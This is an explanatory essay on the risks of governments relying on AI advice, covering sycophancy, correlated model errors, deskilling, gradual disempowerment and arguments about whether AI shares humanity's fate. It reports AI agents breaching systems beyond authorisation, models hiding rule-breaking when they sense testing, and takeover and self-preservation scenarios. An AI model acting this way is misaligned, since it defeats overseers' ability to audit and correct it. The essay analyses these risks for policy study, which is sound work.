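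There is some evidence that an AI adviser could favour a plan now and reject it later, even if only the date had changed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a future outcome falls quickly with delay at first and then more slowly. People often discount this way too, and it can make them abandon their own plans. Suppose that something *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its full value, and a country could spend $60 in ten years' time to gain $100 ten years after that. Today, the cost is worth $30 and the benefit $33, so the plan looks good. After ten years, the cost is $60 and the benefit is worth only $50, so the plan looks bad. An adviser that discounts this way could keep recommending that a country cut its emissions later.

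*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), however, found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested, some of them quite small. All these experiments involved modest sums over at most five years, so they are weak evidence of how a model would weigh the climate of 2100. It would be safer to state the discount rate in the question, since capable models followed a stated rate accurately in *EconEvals*.

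Fairness is harder to put into a number. In another *EconEvals* test, models assigned tasks to workers, and paying everybody equally reduced the company's revenue by about 30%. The models had instructions to pursue both revenue and equal pay, but not how to weigh them. Three otherwise capable models, including GPT-5, tended to choose extreme allocations and varied a lot from one run to the next. If two countries used such a model to divide their water, the result might depend on which run they used.

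### When a measurable target replaces the goal

Officials usually have to give an AI a target they can measure, and the target is never quite the same as the goal. Suppose two governments want to preserve an aquifer they share, and ask an AI to plan the pumping to raise the average water level in 20 monitoring wells. The AI could do this by moving the pumps away from those wells. The readings would improve while the aquifer kept emptying.

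A measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law. This applies to human planners too, but a powerful search makes it worse. Somebody comparing five plans may never come across one that gets a very good score by exploiting a gap in the measurements, while a system comparing a million plans probably will.

The EPA acknowledges that its estimates of climate damage leave out extreme weather, most effects of changes in rainfall, and the risk of crossing a threshold beyond which change is sudden, so these harms count as zero. An experienced economist would know this and allow for it, but an AI told to minimise the estimated damage would have no reason to avoid a policy that made crossing a threshold more likely.

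### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Training can make language models more likely to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy, because developers reward models partly for answers that people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving somebody. Participants rated the agreeable answers higher and trusted the model more for giving them. The study was about personal conflicts, and newer models may behave differently, so the figure can't simply be applied to policy advice, but ministers have at least as much reason as anyone else to prefer an adviser who agrees with them.

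Sycophancy could do particular damage in negotiations. If two governments each ask the same model whether their claim to 60% of the same water is reasonable, and it says yes to both, each will enter the talks more confident and less willing to compromise. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that agreeable answers discourage people from evaluating them critically, and in this case neither government would see what the model had told the other.

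This is at least fairly easy to test for. An official can ask the same question twice, once as a supporter of the policy and once as an opponent, to see whether the recommendation depends on who is asking.

### The same mistake everywhere

When ten governments each get separate advice, a few will get it wrong, but the others can notice and help. That protection disappears if all ten get it wrong together. Suppose each government's AI is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how often six or more of the ten would be wrong at once.

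| Where the errors come from | Chance that six or more are wrong together |
|---|---|
| Each government's errors are independent | 0.015% |
| Half of each government's errors come from a flaw that all the models share | 5% |
| All ten use one model and ask it the same question | 10% |

Each government's AI is equally reliable in all three rows, so no government could detect the danger from its own AI's record. The middle row is the most worrying because the ten governments have sensibly bought different models. If half of the errors are shared, a joint failure is still more than 300 times as likely as with independent models.

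Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection.

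These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Shared mistakes matter a lot to anyone who treats agreement between models as a sign of truth. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so governments that all buy the best available models may end up with systems that make very similar mistakes.

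Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about real events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

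n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasts. For the three models, this comes to 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1.

Part of the correlation arises because a surprising event makes every forecaster who called it unlikely wrong in the same direction, however independently they were thinking. But this affects people too, so it can't easily explain the gap. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters and found none, although the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also unusually skilled and probably less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

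A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting wasn't a reliable way to find which one. Correlated errors may not fully explain the vote's lower score, because weak models probably lowered it too.

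Using one AI to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right whenever they made the same mistake.

Shared errors can also shut out good ideas. In a simulated job market with 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the firms chose at random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were no doubt poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject. But if the funders of medical research all used AI to screen proposals, they might all reject an unusual vaccine only because the models made similar mistakes.

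### Advisers with other aims

An AI can cause any of the problems above without having aims of its own, but a misaligned AI's advice would be even harder to check.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

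These incidents show that a capable system can pursue a good score in ways nobody intended. None of the systems was advising a government, though, and the incidents aren't evidence that any model has slanted its policy advice.

Tests may also be misleading. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed someone was testing them. Suppose an AI gives slanted advice on 1% of questions. An auditor who examined 100 random answers, and could recognise the slant, would find at least one case 63% of the time. But if the AI could tell which questions came from the auditor, the auditor might find none.

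### Loyal helpers who miss the problem

An entirely loyal adviser could still overlook what matters most. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this by supposing that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants understand it. He imagines several versions of this arrangement, and something goes wrong in each.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
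|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease kills the ants, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters, by any means | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| Study the world, but only give advice | They can point out food and predators but can't explain infection |
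| Study and act, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |

The first version is the most relevant to governments. The humans in it do every task well and aren't especially troubled when the ants start dying, because nobody has given them a task that involves disease. Similarly, an AI that faithfully answered every question about how much water to pump might never mention a contaminant that no official had asked about.

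Giving the helpers more freedom creates a different difficulty. In another version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so the humans build spaceships. The council's members disagree about this, and they cannot ask the ants.

The comparison with ants probably makes the human position look too hopeless, because people can run experiments and often check that something works without understanding why. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain. If an AI proposed a drug that nobody understood, a randomised trial could still show whether patients got better. But this kind of test needs many cases and a reasonably quick result, and a treaty or a plan for the world's climate offers neither.

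Conitzer doubts that people could understand whatever a superintelligence discovered, even with effort and help. He points out that after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But he accepts that much alignment research concerns more modest systems. If an AI were only somewhat more capable than its users, its explanations would be more useful to them than explanations were to the ants.

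### What can institutions do?

The easiest remedy is to separate value judgements from facts. Governments could require an AI adviser to show its recommendation at several discount rates, as the EPA did with its estimates. Ministers would then have to choose a rate in public and defend it. This would expose the disagreement but not settle it. It would also work only for judgements that somebody has noticed and can write down.

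Governments could also consult independent models, provided they choose ones that differ from each other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examined a method that learned how to weight 15 models' forecasts when combining them. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, and hardly favoured those that were individually accurate. But if the best models are growing more alike, suitable ones may become hard to find. A physical measurement or a panel of people who haven't seen the AI's answer would probably add more than another AI model.

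Publishing an AI's short-term forecasts would build a record of its accuracy long before the final result is known. An AI that recommended a 50-year plan for the aquifer could also predict next year's level in each test well, and officials could publish its errors. But good and bad models may give similar predictions for a long time, as the World3 scenarios did until about 2020. It would help to publish first the forecasts on which rival models' predictions differ soonest.

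Making decisions in stages limits the harm if they turn out to be wrong. The two governments might try the new quotas in one district for three years, after which the old rules return unless both agree to continue. That trial wouldn't show what happens after 30 years, and some choices can't be made in stages because they are irreversible, such as using a gene drive to wipe out a species. Waiting for evidence can also be dangerous if the aquifer is already close to turning salty.

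A named official should also be responsible for the decision, so that officials can't blame the AI if it turns out badly. Accountability gives them a reason to question the advice, but it doesn't help them find its flaws. The incentive is also weak when the harm will appear decades after they have left office.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. An amendment delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

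Even then, the article may not cover the most important advice. The Act lists safety components in the water supply as a high-risk use, so the article could apply to an AI that controls the pumps. An AI that advised ministers on how to divide the aquifer between two countries would probably fall outside the list, although its mistakes could affect far more people and take much longer to discover.

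## What is lost by waiting for AI or depending on it?

Relying on AI can cause harm even when the AI works. People may put off things they could do today because they expect AI to solve the problem later. Once they rely on it, they may lose the skills and bargaining power they would need to manage without it.

### How a promise delays action

Researchers who study carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air) call this kind of delay "mitigation deterrence". *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018) defines it as the prospect that introducing, or even considering, another climate measure will reduce or delay cuts in emissions.

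The delay isn't always harmful. If a cheap machine really could remove a tonne of carbon for every tonne a country emitted, the country would lose fairly little by building the machine instead of closing its coal plants, though it would miss out on the cleaner air that closing them brings. The danger grows the more people overestimate how well the new technology can replace emissions cuts. Markusson and colleagues add that a new clean-energy technology can also delay cuts if governments wait for it instead of building the low-carbon power they already know how to build.

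That gap is especially hard to judge for AI because "AI will solve it" doesn't specify a machine or an amount, whereas somebody who doubts a plan for carbon removal can at least ask how much land and energy it would need. Markusson et al. warn in *Beyond ‘doing both’* that companies may not even specify what kind of carbon removal they are counting on, and that merely expecting it can delay emissions cuts before anyone has invested much. They cite estimates that deterring cuts in this way could push warming 0.3 to 1.5°C past the 1.5°C limit. These estimates are very rough because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the promise of carbon removal.

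Schön and colleagues describe a broader habit of mind they call digital solutionism, the belief that technology, and AI in particular, can solve social and environmental problems without any change in how economies work, how much people consume or who holds power. They argue that companies use the promise of future AI solutions to justify using a lot of resources now. That is a fair criticism of some companies, but a person can expect a great deal from AI without being a solutionist. By waiting, people lose only what they could have achieved in the meantime. Nobody has a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, so hoping that AI will find one delays very little. But a country that waits for AI to fix its emissions is putting off wind farms it could build this year.

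### Have experiments found this effect?

The experimental evidence that learning about technological fixes lowers support for climate policy is rather weak. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) had 984 American adults read about carbon removal. Reading about some kinds of carbon removal indirectly lowered support for climate policies, because it made climate change seem less threatening. But later experiments by Hart and his colleagues found very small effects or none, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. It also found little effect in either direction, and the exceptions involved extreme messengers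 and framings.

Those exceptions may matter for AI. In 2019, Raimi and colleagues tested descriptions of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A very optimistic description made Americans less supportive of cutting emissions, but a more moderate one didn't. Altman's talk of fixing the climate is much closer to the very optimistic description.

These experiments also measure only what the public thinks. Corry (2025), in a discussion of *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, objects that public opinion may not decide whether cuts go ahead. A minister can postpone a carbon tax, or a steel company can keep an old furnace for another decade, without voters changing their minds. An experiment in which people read a few paragraphs couldn't detect such delays.

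No experiment seems to have tested whether promises about AI weaken support for cutting emissions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closest. Some of its 2,142 American participants were given good news about AI and the environment, such as its use in saving energy in buildings. On a scale from −100 to 100, this raised their belief that AI would help the environment by about 21 points and their support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by 4 points, which could easily be chance.

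Most Americans don't appear to be waiting for AI to save the climate. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that in an October 2025 poll, Americans were nearly twice as likely to say AI would do more to hurt the environment as to say it would do more to help. If AI is delaying climate action, the delay more likely comes from decisions by governments and companies.

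### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, whether the world could meet its climate goals as well as AI's energy needs. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he said the world would miss the goals regardless because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He expected companies to become more efficient on their own to avoid large power bills. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* also quotes him as saying that "we're not going to get there through conservation".

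Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* accuses Schmidt of excusing the technology industry's rising emissions, and notes that he funds the think tank whose conference he spoke at. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to examine it closely.

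A bigger problem with Schmidt's reasoning is that improved batteries don't make the world better organised. His bet can succeed only if AI also helps countries cooperate or, as with solar power, makes clean energy so cheap that they have less need to. Climate goals also aren't all or nothing, because even if the world misses 1.5°C, there is an enormous difference between 2°C and 3°C of warming.

Naomi Klein, a writer and professor of climate justice, rejects the idea that the current race to build AI can serve climate goals. In *Reframing Impact*, Klein (2026) argues that people already have the technology they need, and that the world can either leave fossil fuels behind in time or cover itself in data centres. "We can't do both," she says. In her view, data centres gave gas companies a new market just when solar power had become cheaper than gas. She does see a use for smaller AI systems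 trained on carefully chosen data.

Heiman (2026), in *Don’t Wait for AI to “Fix” the Climate Crisis*, is more sympathetic to AI and wants people to treat it as "an addition, not a replacement". She argues that even if somebody suddenly knew how to build a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor, it would still take decades to build the reactors, connect them and train people to run them. So even if AI does produce a breakthrough, the benefits could come late.

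### What would a ten-year wait cost?

Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The Global Carbon Project put emissions in 2025 at about 42 billion tonnes, including those from clearing forests. Ten more years at that level would add

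10 × 42 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.19°C,

or anywhere from 0.11°C to 0.26°C across the likely range.

Nobody could avoid all of that warming, because emissions can't stop overnight. But making the same cuts ten years later still adds the full 0.19°C, as the table shows for emissions that fall in a straight line to zero.

| Path | Emitted from now on (billion tonnes) | Further warming |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and take 25 years | 525 | 0.24°C |
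| Wait ten years, then take 25 years | 945 | 0.43°C |
| Wait ten years, then take 15 years | 735 | 0.33°C |
| Wait ten years, then take five years | 525 | 0.24°C |

The third path reaches zero in the same year as the first but causes about 0.1°C more warming. To make up for the wait completely, AI would have to help the world get to zero in five years instead of 25. Even with better designs, people would still have to build replacements for nearly every coal plant, petrol car and blast furnace in those five years.

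AI might instead make it cheap to remove the extra carbon from the air. Ten years of emissions is 420 billion tonnes. Removing that much would cost $42 trillion at $100 a tonne, a price that companies capturing carbon from the air hope to reach one day. Removing it later also wouldn't undo any deaths from heatwaves in the meantime.

Still, the extra warming would reach 0.19°C only if the whole world stopped making progress for ten years, and few governments would go that far. If hopes for AI delayed the world's emissions cuts by one year, that would add about 0.02°C.

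### Do climate action and AI have to compete?

A country can invest in AI without waiting for it, because building a power line and training a model take mostly different people and equipment. Many uses of AI also make existing technology more valuable. For example, a better wind forecast is worth more to a country with more wind farms. Much of the estimated saving in emissions comes from uses of this kind.

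Optimism about technology may even go along with support for climate policy. Joakim Kulin and Ekaterina Rhodes surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in May 2024. They report in *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (DeSmog, 2026) that people who expected innovation to play a central role in solving climate change were more likely to support climate policies. The belief that other countries should act first did more to weaken support. The survey covered technology in general rather than AI and can't show that optimism causes support.

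Klein's claim that "we can't do both" is too strong for the world as a whole, because data centres use only a small share of electricity. It is more convincing where a data centre and a new electric steel plant are waiting for the same grid connection, or where a utility keeps a gas plant open to power a data centre.

But saying "do both" isn't enough either. Markusson et al. complain that the phrase has become empty in discussions of carbon removal because it doesn't specify how much of each. They recommend separate targets for removing carbon and for cutting emissions, so that a promise of one can't hide a shortfall in the other. Governments could treat AI the same way, planning their cuts as though AI will save no emissions and counting its savings only once somebody has measured them. If AI turned out to be as useful as Schmidt hopes, they would beat their targets.

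### Losing the skill

Depending on AI causes a different loss, because people get worse at things they stop doing. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared examinations that doctors at these clinics did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

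| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it is alarming if a few months with AI could cause this drop.

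The study can't show that the AI caused the fall in detection, though, because it compared two periods and something else may have changed between them. The patients were different people, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may miss more. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, but the bottom row shows that doctors using AI here found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before. Either their skill had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients or the workload had changed. Comparing these clinics with similar ones that never got the AI would help to separate these explanations.

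There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints written by teachers, instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. So even if a hospital maintains its experienced doctors' skills, its young doctors could still fail to learn to work without AI.

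Whole communities can lose knowledge as well. A farming expert told Schön and colleagues that people who depend on AI tools may forget traditional techniques, along with local crops and wild plants that the tools leave out. This was one expert's worry rather than a measured effect, but a community that had forgotten which crops survive a drought would find it hard to relearn this during one.

Losing a skill can be a good trade. Suppose AI raised detection by 6 points when doctors had it, but their loss of skill lowered detection by 6 points when they didn't. Patients would be better off on average as long as doctors had the AI for more than half of their examinations. But the harm would come all at once if a cyberattack or faulty update took the AI from every hospital in the country.

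### Would governments still need their citizens?

People could also lose political power by depending on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI tries to seize control.

They argue that states serve people partly because states need them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, desert or refuse, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of this work, the ruler would lose much of that reason. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, because many depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say in government.

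Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about the economy and culture, and they expect the effects to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers would have more money relative to everyone else, and could spend it lobbying against laws that would restrain them. Each firm or ministry would just be replacing people with something cheaper and better, so no single step need look like a coup.

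One reply is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who get a large share of public spending in rich countries. But pensioners can vote, and humans count the votes and enforce the results. If AI did those jobs as well, the right to vote might protect people less.

Oil states don't all turn out the same way. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so it is a limited test.

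Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the process would get far if developers could make each AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. People would then have capable AI advisers of their own, which could warn them that they were losing power and help them prevent it. This is probably the best reply, and it would work well against dangers that people fail to notice, but less well when people's interests conflict. A perfectly loyal adviser might tell a company that replacing its workers was bad for society, but that its competitors would ruin it if it didn't. This is the free-rider problem again, and to escape it the advisers would have to help people make binding agreements.

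The argument is still mostly theoretical, and governments in 2026 still depend heavily on human workers. But a government with good reasons for handing its water, power and health systems to AI, such as solving shared problems, would still be taking some of the steps that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What makes dependence reversible?

Schön and colleagues distinguish path dependence, where an earlier choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt, from lock-in, where it makes them practically impossible. Which of these a country faces depends largely on how much time it has to recover when the AI fails. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies for a few weeks while its doctors get back into practice. But an electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, so operators who have forgotten how to run it by hand would have no time to relearn.

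Regular practice without AI is the most direct protection. Doctors could do some of their examinations unaided, and a water authority could run its pumps by hand for one day a month. Patients and farmers would get slightly worse service on those days. Unlike a written manual, a drill also shows whether the staff can still cope.

Keeping an independent method running also helps. A weather service that retains its physics-based model can go back to it, but one that dismissed the people who maintained the model would need years to rebuild the team. Contracts matter too, because a ministry can drop an AI system much more easily if it owns its data and can move them to another supplier than if only that system can read its records.

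Political dependence is harder to reverse because the people who would have to restore citizens' power may have gained from its loss. A country could require human judges, election officials and army officers to approve the most important decisions, even if AI could make them faster. It could also give citizens shares in the companies that own the AI, to provide them with an income that doesn't depend on their work. Citizens would have less to bargain with once their government no longer needed them, so they would probably have to win such protections before then.

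## Are humans and AI in the same boat?

The same-boat argument is that humans and AI share a fate, so AI has reasons of its own to protect humans or the planet, much as a government that depends on its workers has a selfish reason to look after them. Some supporters point to a shared need for a cool planet, a working power supply or profitable trade, and others to a shared danger from more capable AI. Other people make a similar argument about countries, which would all suffer if somebody lost control of an AI. Some of these arguments are fairly good, but an AI with a reason to keep certain things going could still give unreliable advice.

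### A planet that machines need too

The British scientist James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth and everything living on it as a single system that regulates itself. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) predicts that AI will develop into electronic beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He thinks people needn't fear these "cyborgs", because they will need living things to keep the Earth cool as the Sun ages and gets hotter. Life helps to do this, for example, by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock argues that "Gaia will keep the peace" between humans and machines, because a war would put this cooling at risk.

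The idea has some merit. Computers have to get rid of their heat, which is harder on a hot planet, and the living world maintains itself without any work from machines. Even a very intelligent machine might hesitate to dismantle a system that has kept the Earth habitable for billions of years.

But the machines could need a cool Earth without needing life. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, asks what would stop such powerful machines from removing the warm atmosphere or turning the planet into processors. According to his review, Lovelock himself imagines huge transmitters at the poles that cool the Earth by beaming junk mail into space. Such a system would have no living parts, and the machines would have plenty of time to build it, since the Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years.

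The argument is even weaker as a reason to protect people. Forests, plankton and microbes cool the planet, while humans have warmed it for the past two centuries. A machine that needed a cool Earth could preserve those organisms without preserving humans. Lovelock himself promises humans little. He says that the cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least", hopes that humans can enjoy a peaceful retirement, and suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

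### Who would keep the power on?

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in 1863, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He predicted that machines would evolve until they ruled people as people rule horses and dogs. He expected them to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He assumed that people would always do the building. The prospect still horrified him, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

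*The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same case about AI. It argues that only a suicidal AI would kill everybody, because it would soon lose its electricity, and that AI has even more reason to cooperate because people can live without it. The essay is right that AI depends on people for now. People repair the power lines, mine the metals and replace the worn-out chips, and no set of robots can yet do all of that.

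Readers of the essay replied that it describes how AI gets its power today, and that this could change. One pointed out that Uber depended on human drivers and tried to develop driverless cars anyway. Another described how an AI might persuade people to build it some general-purpose robots, then use those to run the power stations and build more robots. The essay's writer accepts that AI will one day be able to manage without people, but expects robots to improve slowly, and doubts that AI would turn on humanity any more than a grown child would murder its parents. At that point, the argument rests on the AI's goodwill and no longer on its need for people to keep the power on. How long the dependence lasts therefore matters a lot. Mohseni has studied the question with formal models, as have Lo and Zhao.

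An AI that depended on people but meant to get rid of them would have to wait, and probably behave well, until it could replace them. That gives people time to notice a problem. It also means good behaviour during the wait is weak evidence of what the AI would do afterwards.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Humans depend on farm animals, as one reader noted, but few people would want to live like a battery hen. An AI that cared only about its power supply wouldn't need everyone. Fewer than one person in fifty works in energy, so the AI would have reason to protect those workers and the people who fed and housed them, but not a village of farmers on the other side of the world.

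### Would an AI gain more from trade than from conflict?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make an argument that could apply even if AI could survive without humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) starts from a situation in which people want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and the AI can't achieve its goals if they succeed. Each side is tempted to strike first, although both would be better off at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the public goods game.

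Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI that owns nothing and may not exist tomorrow has little to lose by fighting, but it would have a lot to lose if it could earn money for many years and rely on the courts to make its customers pay. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would have little effect because it doesn't create trade.

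For this to work, people must have something to sell. Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think they would, even if AI were better at everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, explains the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
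| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but both countries gain from trade. Freedonia spends 8 hours making extra buns and saves the 9 hours it would have needed to make the hot dogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hot dogs and saves 20 hours on buns.

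Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, doesn't think this would keep anyone alive. The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but conquering Sylvania and using its land might be better still. When cars replaced horses, many horses went to slaughter because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, Europeans often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than they would have by trading with them.

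Yudkowsky also doesn't think that the size of space would keep people safe. The Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give. Still, if sparing the Earth takes so little, an AI that cared about people even slightly would probably do it. People's survival would then depend on the AI's goals rather than on anything they could sell.

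Yudkowsky was answering people who want AI development to go faster, not Salib and Goldstein, who rely on conflict being costly as well as on trade being profitable. An inequality shows how the two combine. Suppose that an AI gains *g* a year from trading with people. If it took the land, energy and materials that people use, it would gain *R* a year instead, but the conflict would cost it *C* once. If the AI discounts the future at a rate *r*, a yearly gain of *g* that lasts for ever is worth *g*/*r* today, and peace is the better choice when

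g/r > R/r − C, which is the same as g + rC > R.

Comparative advantage shows only that *g* is more than zero. With *R* at 100, *g* at 20 and *r* at 5%, the AI would prefer peace only if a conflict cost it more than 1,600, or 16 years' worth of everything it could take. People's leverage is what they can withhold from an AI (*g*) and the costs they can impose on it (*C*).

Legal rights would probably raise *g*, because trade is worth more to an AI that can keep what it earns. Their effect on *C* is less clear, because an AI with property has something for a court to seize but could also spend its money on defending itself or lobbying for laws that suit it. A court can also penalise an AI only if somebody can enforce its judgments. The proposal is therefore most convincing for AI systems about as capable as people, which are the ones Salib and Goldstein mainly had in mind.

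### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

A much more capable AI endangers people because nobody can be sure of its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would endanger existing AI systems for the same reason. Most accounts of how AI could become uncontrollable assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, since more ability helps with almost any goal. Salib thinks it would usually have good reason not to. (He writes of an AI's fears and reasons, but his argument only needs AI systems to act as if they had them.)

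An AI that makes paper clips might consider building a better version of itself. If it rewarded the new version only for the clips that version makes, it would be building a competitor. It could instead give both versions exactly the same programmed target, but training often teaches a system a goal that only resembles the target. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in a place where there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, as though it had learned to value them for their own sake. The old paper clip maker might likewise have learned to value bending wire and the new one casting metal, in which case the old system would see the new one as a dangerous failure.

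Exact copies don't fully solve this. If the AI's goal is to maximise the clips that *it* makes, every copy is another competitor for wire.

According to Salib, what an AI would do depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, see the danger in doing so, and align an improved version with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
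|---|---|---|
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves without stopping | High |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

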